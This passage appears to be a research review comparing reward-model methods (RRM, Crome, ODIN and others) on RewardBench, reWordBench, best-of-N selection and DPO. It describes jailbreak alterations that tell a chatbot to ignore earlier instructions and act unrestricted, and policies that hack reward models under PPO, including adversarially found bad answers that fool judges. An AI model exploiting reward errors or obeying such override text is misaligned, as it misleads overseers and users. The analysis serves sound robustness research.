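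The ordinary model was also a fairly weak baseline. Lambert and colleagues' leaderboard includes a pairwise model from RLHFlow, the group that assembled Liu and colleagues' training mixture. That model averages 87.1% over the same four categories and gets 65.8% on Chat Hard, about the same as RRM. It starts from Llama 3 instead of Gemma 2, so the comparison shows only that the choice of starting model and training recipe can matter as much as the augmentation.

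### Crome's gain is mostly on Safety and Reasoning

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2-9B-IT. These are averages over three training runs:

| | Pairwise: ordinary | RRM | Crome | Bradley–Terry: ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 | 97.26 | 97.21 | 96.28 |
| Chat Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 | 58.85 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
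| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 | 69.30 | 73.13 | 84.05 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 | 91.17 | 94.35 | 95.70 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |

Crome leads RRM by 5.3 points in the pairwise setting, and more than nine tenths of that lead comes from Safety and Reasoning. In the Bradley–Terry setting, the lead shrinks to 2.0 points, and Crome scores 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat Hard, a difference of about 15 items. The averages vary little between runs (the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the pairwise RRM and Crome models), so luck in training is unlikely to explain the overall lead.

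Srivastava and colleagues repeated both settings with two other starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Across all six combinations of setting and model, Crome's average is higher than RRM's by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Crome leads by at least 6 points on Safety and at least 1 on Reasoning. On Chat Hard, it leads in three combinations and trails in the other three.

These experiments also retest RRM with another team, though Google DeepMind employed members of both. RRM had a higher average score than the ordinary model in all six combinations, and it gained 7 to 14 points on Chat Hard each time. The rest of the pattern Liu and colleagues found didn't carry over to UltraFeedback. In the pairwise Gemma-2-9B setting, RRM lost nearly 3 points on Safety and gained slightly on Reasoning. Lu and colleagues' reproduction also found a loss on safety.

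On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data, Crome has no advantage. Among the pairwise models, the ordinary one agrees with 74.6% of the labels, RRM with 75.2% and Crome with 74.0%. If UltraFeedback's labels partly reflect a preference for length and polish, a model that ignores those cues should predict the labels no better, or slightly worse, while doing better on a benchmark with verified answers. But the same numbers would result if the reward model had learned preferences from the oracle's rewrites that are closer to RewardBench's than UltraFeedback's are.

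### The altered items

Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the original paper's description and correspondence with its authors. Their version has 23 alterations instead of 28 and paraphrases with GPT-4o instead of Llama 3, so its scores can be compared with each other but not with the original scores. In the pairwise setting, average accuracy is 60.0% for the ordinary model, 64.7% for RRM and 72.7% for Crome.

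In the run with a published breakdown, Crome beats RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, and its unweighted average gain across all 23 is 9.1 points. Four alterations account for 6.7 of those points, and the median gain is 5.6.

Three of the four alterations are jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text intended to stop a chatbot from refusing. For example, one RewardBench prompt is a request for the passport number of the user's roofer. The altered version puts this request after instructions to ignore earlier instructions and act as an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Refusing is still the right response. Crome is 28 to 51 points more accurate than RRM on these three alterations. This gap largely reflects Crome's advantage on Safety, measured again in a harder test.

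The fourth is the swap of answer formats in maths, where Crome leads by 24.5 points. This result is more informative about spurious cues because the swap puts a preference for certain formats in direct conflict with correctness. Crome's lead over RRM is also consistent here, at 14 to 25 points in all six combinations of starting model and setting.

The gain in robustness looks small when measured by the share of its RewardBench accuracy that each model loses on the altered items. Srivastava and colleagues calculated this loss as 21.8% for the ordinary pairwise model, 21.5% for RRM and 19.8% for Crome. By this measure, Crome does better on altered items mainly because it did better before the alteration. The headline averages would imply a larger difference in losses, 26% for the ordinary model and 17% for Crome, but they compare different mixtures of items because nine of the 23 alterations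 apply only to code, maths or safety.

Crome's worst result is on answers with appended code. The better answer becomes the correct program followed by the buggy one, and the worse answer becomes the buggy program followed by the correct one. Every program ends in a return statement, so the added code never runs and the right choice doesn't change. Crome is 31 percentage points less accurate than RRM on this test, or about 51 of RewardBench's 164 Python items.

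Both answers now contain the same two programs in opposite orders, so a reward model has to determine which one would run. A model that only checked whether correct code appeared somewhere in each answer couldn't choose between them. But not every Crome model fails on this alteration. The pairwise Crome model built from Qwen2.5-7B beats RRM on it by 20 points, and the Bradley–Terry version built from Gemma-2-9B does about as well as RRM.

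### Small losses on RewardBench 2

On RewardBench 2, the ordinary model averages 58.0%, RRM 62.0% and Crome 63.6%. All three are far below the best public models. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct items, leaving out Ties, which has a different scoring rule:

| | Items | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 279 | 265 | 310 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 54 | 60 | 51 |
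| Maths | 183 | 117 | 121 | 113 |
| Safety | 450 | 247 | 258 | 300 |
| Focus | 495 | 290 | 372 | 366 |

Crome comes last on precise instructions and maths, but the gaps are nine items or fewer in each case and could easily be due to chance. Its advantages on factuality and safety are too large to easily be due to chance.

RRM does slightly better than the ordinary reward model on items with precise instructions, although training a model to ignore surface features might be expected to hurt on them. One such instruction is to end every sentence with an emoji. Emojis are a standard example of a spurious attribute, but here the user asked for them.

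The wrong answers in the Focus subset respond to slightly different questions, much like those in the neighbouring-prompt items in Chat Hard. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer describes the environmental damage instead. RRM gets 82 more of these items right than the ordinary model, by far its largest gain on the benchmark. This supports the idea that swapping prompts mainly teaches relevance.

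### When the shorter answer is right

Srivastava and colleagues also tested length bias on the RewardBench items whose better answer is shorter by at least a given number of tokens.

| Minimum difference | Items | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 83.2 |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The ordinary model and RRM do slightly worse as the difference grows, and Crome doesn't.

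A preference for short answers can't be the main reason Crome does well on this test, although a reward model with only that preference would also do well. Crome's category scores imply that it gets more than 91% of the other 1,880 items right, and in many of those the better answer is longer or about the same length.

A bigger problem is that the test probably overlaps with Safety. Refusals are usually short and harmful instructions long, so many of the 761 items in the last row are likely to be refusals. Crome gets about 118 more of those items right than RRM does, and about 92 more right over the whole Safety category. Much of the apparent improvement on length could therefore be the safety improvement counted again. Reporting the test separately for each category would settle this. For now, the swapped maths formats are better evidence that Crome relies less on surface features.

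### More data, or better data?

Crome takes more computation than RRM because a language model has to write the new answers. To compensate, Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM with 25% and 50% more data. Its RewardBench average rose only slightly, from 82.5% to 82.8% with 25% more data and to 82.6% with 50% more. Its reWordBench score rose from 63.9% to 64.5% in both cases.

When trained on a third less data to match RRM, Crome averaged 86.0% on RewardBench, down from 87.9% but still 3.4 points above RRM. Its reWordBench average stayed at about 73%. The amount of data therefore explains some of Crome's lead on RewardBench and none of it on reWordBench.

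The quality of the original data matters much more. Srivastava and colleagues ran another comparison with 20,000 prompts from a preference collection that Skywork selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score well on benchmarks.

| Training data | Method | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20,000 | Ordinary | 78.7 | – |
| Skywork, 20,000 | Ordinary | 85.4 | 76.4 |
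| Skywork, 20,000 | RRM | 88.6 | 79.7 |
| Skywork, 20,000 | Crome | 90.4 | 81.6 |

Without augmentation, switching the training data to Skywork raises the RewardBench average by 6.6 points, as much as Crome adds to an ordinary model trained on all of UltraFeedback. The ordinary Skywork model also scores higher on the altered items (76.4%) than Crome does when trained on UltraFeedback (about 73%).

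Crome still beats RRM when trained on Skywork, but its lead drops to 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on reWordBench. On Safety, the lead drops from 12.4 points to 1.2. An ordinary model trained on Skywork already scores 88.7% on Safety, which leaves much less room for the rewrites to improve it. Crome's large gains on UltraFeedback seem to come partly from filling gaps in that dataset. A developer who already has well-chosen preference data should expect an improvement closer to the Skywork figures.

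### Is Crome copying its oracle?

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the usual oracle, is a much stronger model than the Gemma model that Crome trains. Crome might therefore work by passing the oracle's judgement on to the Gemma model, with the causal structure adding little.

To test this, Srivastava and colleagues had two oracles judge RewardBench directly and compared them with the reward models trained on their rewrites. The second oracle was Gemma-3-27B-IT.

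| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Its student | Gemma-3-27B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.58 | 97.49 | 93.85 | 97.21 |
| Chat Hard | 69.08 | 72.70 | 66.45 | 68.75 |
| Safety | 86.28 | 86.96 | 86.08 | 83.51 |
| Reasoning | 90.91 | 94.55 | 85.45 | 91.13 |
| Average | 84.96 | 87.90 | 82.96 | 85.20 |

Both students scored higher on average than the oracles that taught them, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the method does more than pass on the oracle's preferences. The comparison is less decisive than this suggests, because the oracles judged without rubrics or any special instructions. An oracle might score higher than 84.96% if it wrote a rubric first, as it does when creating training data. The students also learned from UltraFeedback's 60,000 labels, which the oracles didn't use when judging, so a student could beat its oracle and still get most of its improvement from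 that oracle.

Crome's lead over RRM is largest on Safety, where the results look a lot like students copying their oracles. The ordinary reward model scores 77.5%, the Gemini oracle 86.3%, and the Gemini oracle's student 87.0%. The Gemma oracle's student scores slightly below its oracle.

It is also unclear how Srivastava and colleagues made their safety pairs. Their appendix labels its instructions for degrading an answer "Non-Safety", which suggests a separate version for safety prompts, but none appears alongside them. If the safety version turned refusals into harmful answers, the resulting pairs would closely resemble RewardBench's safety items.

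The copying explanation fits the Reasoning results less well. The Gemma oracle scores 85.5%, RRM 87.4%, and the oracle's student 91.1%. This may be because deliberately adding an error to a good solution is easier than judging two finished solutions. An oracle that often fails to spot errors can still insert one, and it is then clear which answer is worse.

Crome gains more accuracy when a better language model serves as the oracle, which writes the augmented answers. With Gemini as the oracle, Crome leads RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench and about 8 on reWordBench. With Gemma, the leads are 2.6 and 3.2, so at least half of the lead depends on the choice of oracle. To isolate the contribution of the rewrites, one could have Gemini relabel the original UltraFeedback pairs and train an ordinary reward model on those labels. If that model matched Crome, the rewrites would be unnecessary.

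### Do the rubrics have to be causal?

Srivastava and colleagues trained another reward model on rewrites that varied five commonly spurious attributes: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. They report that it performed significantly worse than Crome.

The size of the drop depends on how one reads the chart. Its axis shows accuracy relative to the ordinary reward model, and its bars are labeled +4.6 for the average, −0.7 for Chat, +7.1 for Chat Hard, +7.4 for Safety and +4.6 for Reasoning. Crome's gains over the ordinary model are larger than these figures. The labels make most sense as Crome's lead over the model with spurious rubrics, which would put that model at about 83.2%. If they instead show that model's gain over the ordinary one, it scored about 86%.

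On either reading, rewriting answers along the wrong attributes still gave a higher RewardBench average than the ordinary model's 81.2% or RRM's 82.5%, so something in the procedure helps even when the rubrics are bad. The tie pairs may be responsible, if this run included them. Fluency may also have contributed, because it does make an answer better. On the first reading, the choice of attributes accounts for 4.6 of the 6.6 points that Crome gains over the ordinary model, and the rest of the procedure accounts for 2.0.

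The experiment replaces Crome's prompt-specific rubrics with one fixed list of spurious attributes, so the drop could come from the spurious attributes, the fixed list, or both. A run with a fixed list of sensible attributes, such as accuracy and completeness, would separate the two effects. If it worked, such a list would also take less work to deploy, since nobody would need to generate a rubric for every prompt.

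### What the tie pairs add

Srivastava and colleagues write that every version of Crome with tie pairs outperforms the version trained on rewrites alone. Their own charts contradict this. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points, reading the chart labels in the order of the legend. (That order fits the results they state in words, and the category figures average to the overall ones.)

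| Tie pairs | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant-query (standard) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Content-matched | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant-query and content-matched | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

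On RewardBench, the version without ties scores 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than two versions with ties, but gaps that small mean little. On reWordBench, it scores about a point higher than standard Crome. The claim that ties help holds only for some kinds of tie on each benchmark.

Crome has its full advantage on Safety and Reasoning even without ties, so that advantage must come from the rewrites. Irrelevant-query ties add 1.9 points to the RewardBench average, nearly all of it from Chat Hard. With the rewrites alone, Crome scores about 65% on Chat Hard, hardly better than the ordinary model's 63%. As with RRM, the ties probably help by teaching the reward model to match answers to prompts, which half of the Chat Hard items test.

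Srivastava and colleagues describe the ties as a way to suppress spurious cues, and reWordBench tests this more directly. On that benchmark, irrelevant-query ties don't help, but content-matched ties, which keep both answers on topic, improve on the rewrites alone by 3.3 points. One would expect these results if the conditional shortcut were a real problem. However, a few alterations dominate the reWordBench average, and one or two of them could account for a 3-point difference.

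## Do the gains survive best-of-N selection and policy training?

Outside benchmarks, people use a reward model to pick a policy's highest-scoring answers or to train the policy to write answers that score well. Liu et al. and Srivastava et al. tested both uses, through best-of-N selection and DPO, with Gemma-2-9b-it as the starting policy. Both groups report gains, but they disagree about whether RRM makes answers shorter.

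### Why a larger N is a harder test

Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else. In a benchmark of random pairs, this flaw would lower accuracy by at most about 2 points, because few pairs would contain such an answer. Best-of-N selects a flawed answer whenever at least one is sampled, which has a 4% chance of happening at N = 4 and 47% at N = 64. A larger N also lets the policy drift further from the original model.

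Pairwise reward models have a further difficulty, because they need many comparisons to find a winner. Srivastava and colleagues shuffle the N answers, compare the first two, and then match the current winner against each remaining answer in turn. If the model preferred the best answer in 95% of its comparisons, independently each time, that answer would survive the whole sequence 89% of the time at N = 4 but only 48% at N = 32. (The answer that knocks it out may be nearly as good, so the loss of quality could be much smaller than this suggests.)

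### Win rate and length-controlled win rate

Both papers rely on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts. For each prompt, a version of GPT-4 judges the policy's answer against one that GPT-4 wrote. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the policy's answer. The judge tends to favour long answers, so a policy can raise its win rate just by writing more.

The length-controlled win rate tries to correct for this with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

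$$P(\text{policy's answer wins}) = \sigma(q + \phi\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ grows with the difference in length between the two answers, $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's response to that difference, and $q$ covers everything else about the policy and the prompt. After fitting the regression, one sets $\ell$ to zero and averages the resulting probabilities. If $q = 0$ and $\phi\ell = 0.7$, for example, the policy's answer wins 67% of the time, but its length-controlled figure is 50%. The correction doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so a policy whose answers are better because they explain more may lose some of the credit.

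### RRM under best-of-N selection

Liu and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma-2-9b-it and used four reward models to choose among them. They built two of the reward models from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and two from the 2-billion-parameter version.

| Reward model | N | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9B | 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
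| RRM, 9B | 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, 9B | 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, 9B | 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, 2B | 8 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 2,264 |
| RRM, 2B | 8 | 54.4% | 47.2% | 1,749 |
| Ordinary, 2B | 64 | 47.3% | 52.2% | 2,316 |
| RRM, 2B | 64 | 60.4% | 56.5% | 1,870 |

With the 9B models, RRM's length-controlled lead grows from 10.8 points at N = 8 to 22.3 at N = 64. This growth is consistent with RRM having removed errors that affect selection more often as N rises. Without length control, the lead is only 3.1 points at N = 8 and 5.4 at N = 64. Most of the length-controlled lead comes from RRM's answers getting slightly better verdicts while being about 40% shorter.

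In the 2B results, ranking accuracy is only loosely related to how well the model selects answers. Swapping prompts raised the 2B model's RewardBench average by only 1.2 points but its length-controlled win rate at N = 64 by 13.1 points. The ordinary 2B model also has a higher length-controlled win rate than the ordinary 9B model, although its RewardBench average is almost 10 points lower. This may be mainly because it picks shorter answers.

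### A planted phrase

It is hard to say how much a reward model should ignore length, so Liu and colleagues also planted a cue unrelated to quality. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data and to none of the rejected ones, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the modified data.

To test the two models, they sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and put the phrase in front of each answer with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. If the phrase had no effect on a reward model's scores, the selected answers would contain it at the rate it was inserted. If a reward model always scored answers with the phrase highest, it would select one whenever at least one sample had the phrase. At a 5% insertion rate, that would be 34% of prompts at N = 8 and 96% at N = 64.

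RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they put some chosen answers in bold, added an emoji to some, and tested for the emoji.

This is some of the better evidence against the conditional shortcut because all the test answers are on-topic. In the original training pairs, the phrase appears only in preferred answers, so an RRM that had learned to ignore it only in off-topic answers would still favor it, as the ordinary model does. But a fixed phrase inserted at random is easy to unlearn because it is unrelated to anything that makes an answer good. Length and confident wording are related to answer quality, so the result may not carry over to them.

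### Crome under best-of-N selection

Srivastava and colleagues sampled answers to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, used each reward model to select one answer per prompt, and used GPT-4 to compare Crome's selections with those of each other model.

| N | Crome wins | Ordinary wins | Tie | Crome wins | RRM wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
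| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

Crome's wins rise steadily with N, but so do its losses, because ties become rarer. Many ties are presumably cases where both models picked the same answer, which happens less often when there are more answers to choose from. Excluding ties, Crome wins 66% to 67% of comparisons at every N, so its advantage stays about the same as selection gets stronger.

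Crome's margin over RRM is also almost the same as its margin over the ordinary model. Srivastava and colleagues didn't compare RRM with the ordinary model directly, but by this measure RRM seems to select no better. The verdicts aren't corrected for length, so the fair comparison is with RRM's uncorrected lead in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which was only 3 to 5 points. In addition, about a quarter of the prompts come from RewardBench's Safety category, where RRM did worse than the ordinary model in the same pairwise setting.

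On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the answers Crome selected were correct more often than those selected by either rival model as N rose to 16. All three models stayed between roughly 85% and 89%, so Crome led by a few points at most. The result is still useful evidence because the problems have known answers, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

### Selection makes harmful answers more common

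WildGuardTest contains both harmful and harmless prompts. Srivastava and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, selected one with each reward model, and labeled the selected answer with the WildGuard classifier.

| N | Harmful prompts answered harmfully: ordinary | RRM | Crome | Harmless prompts refused: ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
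| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that Crome's lead over the ordinary model widens from 0.6 points at N = 2 to 2.7 at N = 32. But the share of harmful answers rises with N under all three reward models. It rises by 7.2 points with Crome and 9.3 with the ordinary model, and Crome selects more harmful answers at N = 32 than the ordinary model does at N = 8.

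For the share of harmful answers to rise with N, a reward model must on balance rank harmful answers above safe ones. Suppose Gemma writes a harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time. At N = 32, there is a 97% chance that at least one sample is harmful. A reward model that ranked the answers at random would still pick a harmful one 10% of the time at any N, and one that always ranked safe answers higher would pick a harmful one only if all 32 samples were harmful. Refusals of harmless prompts mostly fall as N grows, which suggests that all three reward models score compliant answers higher than refusals.

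This is hard to reconcile with Crome's 87% accuracy on RewardBench's Safety questions. One possible reason is that RewardBench compares clear refusals with clearly harmful texts, whereas the samples here all come from one safety-trained model, whose harmful answers may be more hedged or partial. WildGuard also mislabels some answers, and selection could favour those. Whatever the cause, a developer who wanted fewer harmful answers from this policy would do better to use a smaller N than to switch from the ordinary reward model to Crome and raise N to 32.

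Lamparth and colleagues note that Crome's rate of unnecessary refusals is only 0.1 to 0.7 points above the ordinary model's at every N. They add that Srivastava and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates for these policy results, so it is unclear how reliable a lead of 2 or 3 points is.

### DPO, and a conflict over length

Both papers also used their reward models to label answers for DPO and tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2. Both papers include ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length and then uses only the quality reward.

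| Reward model | Liu: length-controlled | Liu: win rate | Liu: length | Srivastava: length-controlled | Srivastava: win rate | Srivastava: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | – | – | – |
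| Crome | – | – | – | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points, while ODIN, which targets only length, raised it by 14.8. Much of RRM's benefit in this test could therefore come from correcting length, with a smaller part from other cues. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, RRM raised the average from 7.27 to 8.31, and ODIN reached 8.39.

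Leaving out the tie pairs lowered RRM's AlpacaEval score by less than a point and raised its MT-Bench score to 8.44. The pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one seem to produce nearly all of the gain. This fits poorly with the causal argument, which treats the ties as equally important, and with the design of Crome, whose only off-topic pairs are ties.

Crome has the highest length-controlled win rate in its own paper, 3.7 points above RRM. Without length control, RRM leads by 1.1 points, and the three policies other than ODIN's are within 2 points of each other. Neither table includes Gemma-2-9b-it before DPO, so the results compare the reward models but don't show how much any of them improved the policy.

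The length figures for RRM conflict. Liu and colleagues' RRM policy wrote answers 29% shorter than the ordinary model's policy, while Srivastava and colleagues' RRM policy wrote answers 6% longer. Crome's policy wrote answers only 4% shorter than the ordinary one's, which is surprising given how far Crome outscored the ordinary model on RewardBench items whose better answer was shorter.

The training schedules differ in ways that could matter. Liu and colleagues drew all their answers from the starting model and trained on them for at most two passes. Srivastava and colleagues ran three rounds, drawing four new answers per prompt from the updated policy each time, and used a learning rate 2.5 times as high. Any remaining bias toward longer answers can compound over rounds. If each round made answers 20% longer, three rounds would make them 73% longer. This compounding may explain why most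 of the policies in the second experiment are so wordy.

Extra rounds don't easily explain why RRM's policy overtook the ordinary one, though. That probably required the two RRM reward models to have different preferences, and they were trained on different data. Srivastava and colleagues used only UltraFeedback, one of three sources in Liu and colleagues' mixture whose chosen answers were clearly longer on average. The filter may also have contributed, because it left Liu and colleagues with a training set that leaned towards shorter winners, and a set built from UltraFeedback alone might not. Random partners from a mixture of short chats and long worked solutions also probably differ more in length than those from a single source, so they may penalise a length cue more strongly.

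Srivastava and colleagues' longer answers weren't simply padded, at least by the judge's scoring, because RRM's length-controlled win rate rose too. An easy check would be to have both RRM reward models choose among the same 64 samples and compare the lengths of their picks, which would rule out the training schedule as a cause of any difference. Until someone does this, shorter answers look like a result of Liu and colleagues' particular set-up rather than a dependable effect of swapping prompts.

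ODIN's results also conflict. It beat the ordinary model by 15 length-controlled points in one paper and lost to it by 11 in the other, although its policies wrote short answers in both. Since results differed this much between two papers that used the same starting policy, the 3.7-point gap between Crome and RRM could easily depend on the set-up.

### The judges have biases too

Language models judged all of these results except those on GSM8K and WildGuardTest. Length control addresses one known bias of such judges, but not the preference for formatting that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo. A policy that learned to use more bold type and lists would probably gain in both kinds of win rate, while one that learned to use fewer would probably lose. Neither RRM's nor Crome's DPO results include a count of formatting, so it is unclear whether this bias raised or lowered their win rates.

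The length correction can have very different effects on policies with similar average lengths. Liu and colleagues' three main RRM policies average between 1,723 and 1,770 characters, yet the correction lowers the win rate by 5.5 points for best-of-8, barely changes it for best-of-64, and raises it by 9.2 points for DPO. The correction depends on length differences on each prompt, which an average can hide, but such varied effects are a reason to be cautious about small gaps in win rate.

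Judges can also miss flaws that a policy has learned to exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the bad answer to an ordinary one and a judge disagreed. Against one leading reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the attack succeeded 83% of the time according to human annotators, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% according to Llama 405B. Some of that gap arises because the model judges had to give the same verdict with the answers in both orders. But Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the attacks may fool the judges. If a judge misses the same flaws as the reward model, it will count reward hacking as improvement.

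### Is there a test under reinforcement learning?

Neither the RRM paper nor the Crome paper used PPO or GRPO, a similar algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues chose DPO to keep the evaluation stable. In these DPO runs, the reward model ranks four or five answers per prompt and does this once or a few times. Under PPO, the policy gets a new score at every step and can exploit an error in the reward model much more.

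Some failures appear only after many training steps, so a short run can miss them. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a policy built from Gemma2-9B and trained with plain PPO began to hack its reward model after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate eventually fell to zero. A policy built from Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually under the same training and showed no obvious collapse, so a successful run on one model is weak evidence that others will avoid hacking.

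Ranking accuracy is little help in predicting such failures. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on maths solutions and ran PPO with each. InfoRM, which is designed to filter out information irrelevant to preference, ranked 66.1% of test pairs correctly, against 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. PPO raised the policy's share of correct final answers from 66.9% to 67.8% with the ordinary model, but lowered it to 48.0% with InfoRM. The comparison did not include RRM or Crome, and neither is among the main baselines in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which tests corrections for length under PPO.

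Bukharin and colleagues come closest to running the missing test, at least for RRM. They built an RRM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the HelpSteer2 preference data, trying two, three and five times the original amount of data. They then trained a policy against it with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They call RRM "quite a strong baseline", but their own method, which trains the reward model on the bad answers found by the attacks, kept the policy improving for longer and was much more stable.

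This is encouraging for RRM, because an outside team found it useful with a different model, different data and harsher optimization. But the test used only 128 held-out prompts and model judges, and training against RRM was less stable than training against a reward model trained on deliberate attacks. RRM's random answers from other prompts contain only cues already in the dataset. A policy under reinforcement learning can find new ones, such as the gibberish in the middle of long answers that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B rewarded. Swapping existing answers offers no obvious protection against text that none of them contain. Crome seems to have had no comparable test.

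## What other ways are there to make a reward model ignore spurious cues?

Researchers have also tried to make reward models ignore spurious cues by using other kinds of training data, changing the model or its loss, and correcting its scores afterward. Many of these methods, unlike RRM and Crome, need someone to name the cue in advance. Several also treat any correlation between the cue and the reward as bias, which is a problem when good answers really do tend to have more of the cue.

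### Pairs aimed at named biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) chose five biases to remove: those toward length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To measure each bias, they used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs that differ mainly in that feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs. Reward models trained on Skywork's preference collection disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of pairs on average.

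One remedy starts from training pairs in which neither answer shows a particular bias. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add that bias, and the reward model learns to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewrite. Nobody has to judge the new pair, provided that the added bias doesn't improve the rejected answer.

Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the average disagreement to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since before fine-tuning the models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often.

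This design encourages the reward model to penalise the cue, because the answer with the added bias loses every new pair. If the better answer in a pair leads by 1 in quality ($S = 1$) and has less of the cue ($A = -1$), the formula $2S$, which ignores the cue, gives that answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The formula $2S - A$, which penalises the cue, gives 0.95 and so has the lower loss. Adding tie pairs, each made of an answer and an equally good copy with more of the cue, would discourage the model from either penalising or favouring the cue.

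### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, also trained a reward model to resist such alterations. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains numerical ratings, so they could fit scores directly. For an answer $y$ with rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$ written by Llama 3, they minimised

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. They compared this with ordinary augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same rating as the original. If $m$ is the average of the two scores, the ordinary augmentation loss can be rewritten as

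$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde y) - s\big)^2 = 2(m-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Ordinary augmentation therefore penalises the gap too, but with a weight of 0.5 instead of 10.

The reward model trained for consistency was 3.2 to 4.3 points more accurate than a standard one on altered Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning items, but 2.2 points less accurate on altered Safety items. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the training generalized to other changes. It also lowered accuracy on the original items in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues then used both models to choose among 64 answers and to select data for fine-tuning. A Llama judge preferred the results from the consistency-trained model in up to 59% of cases.

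This method doesn't require anyone to name the spurious cues. Like Crome's paraphrase ties, though, it can only remove the influence of cues that the paraphrases change, and paraphrases usually keep padding and flattery.

### Bad answers found by attack

Bukharin and colleagues used their attacks to find a reward model's unknown errors and correct them. The attacking policy's reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

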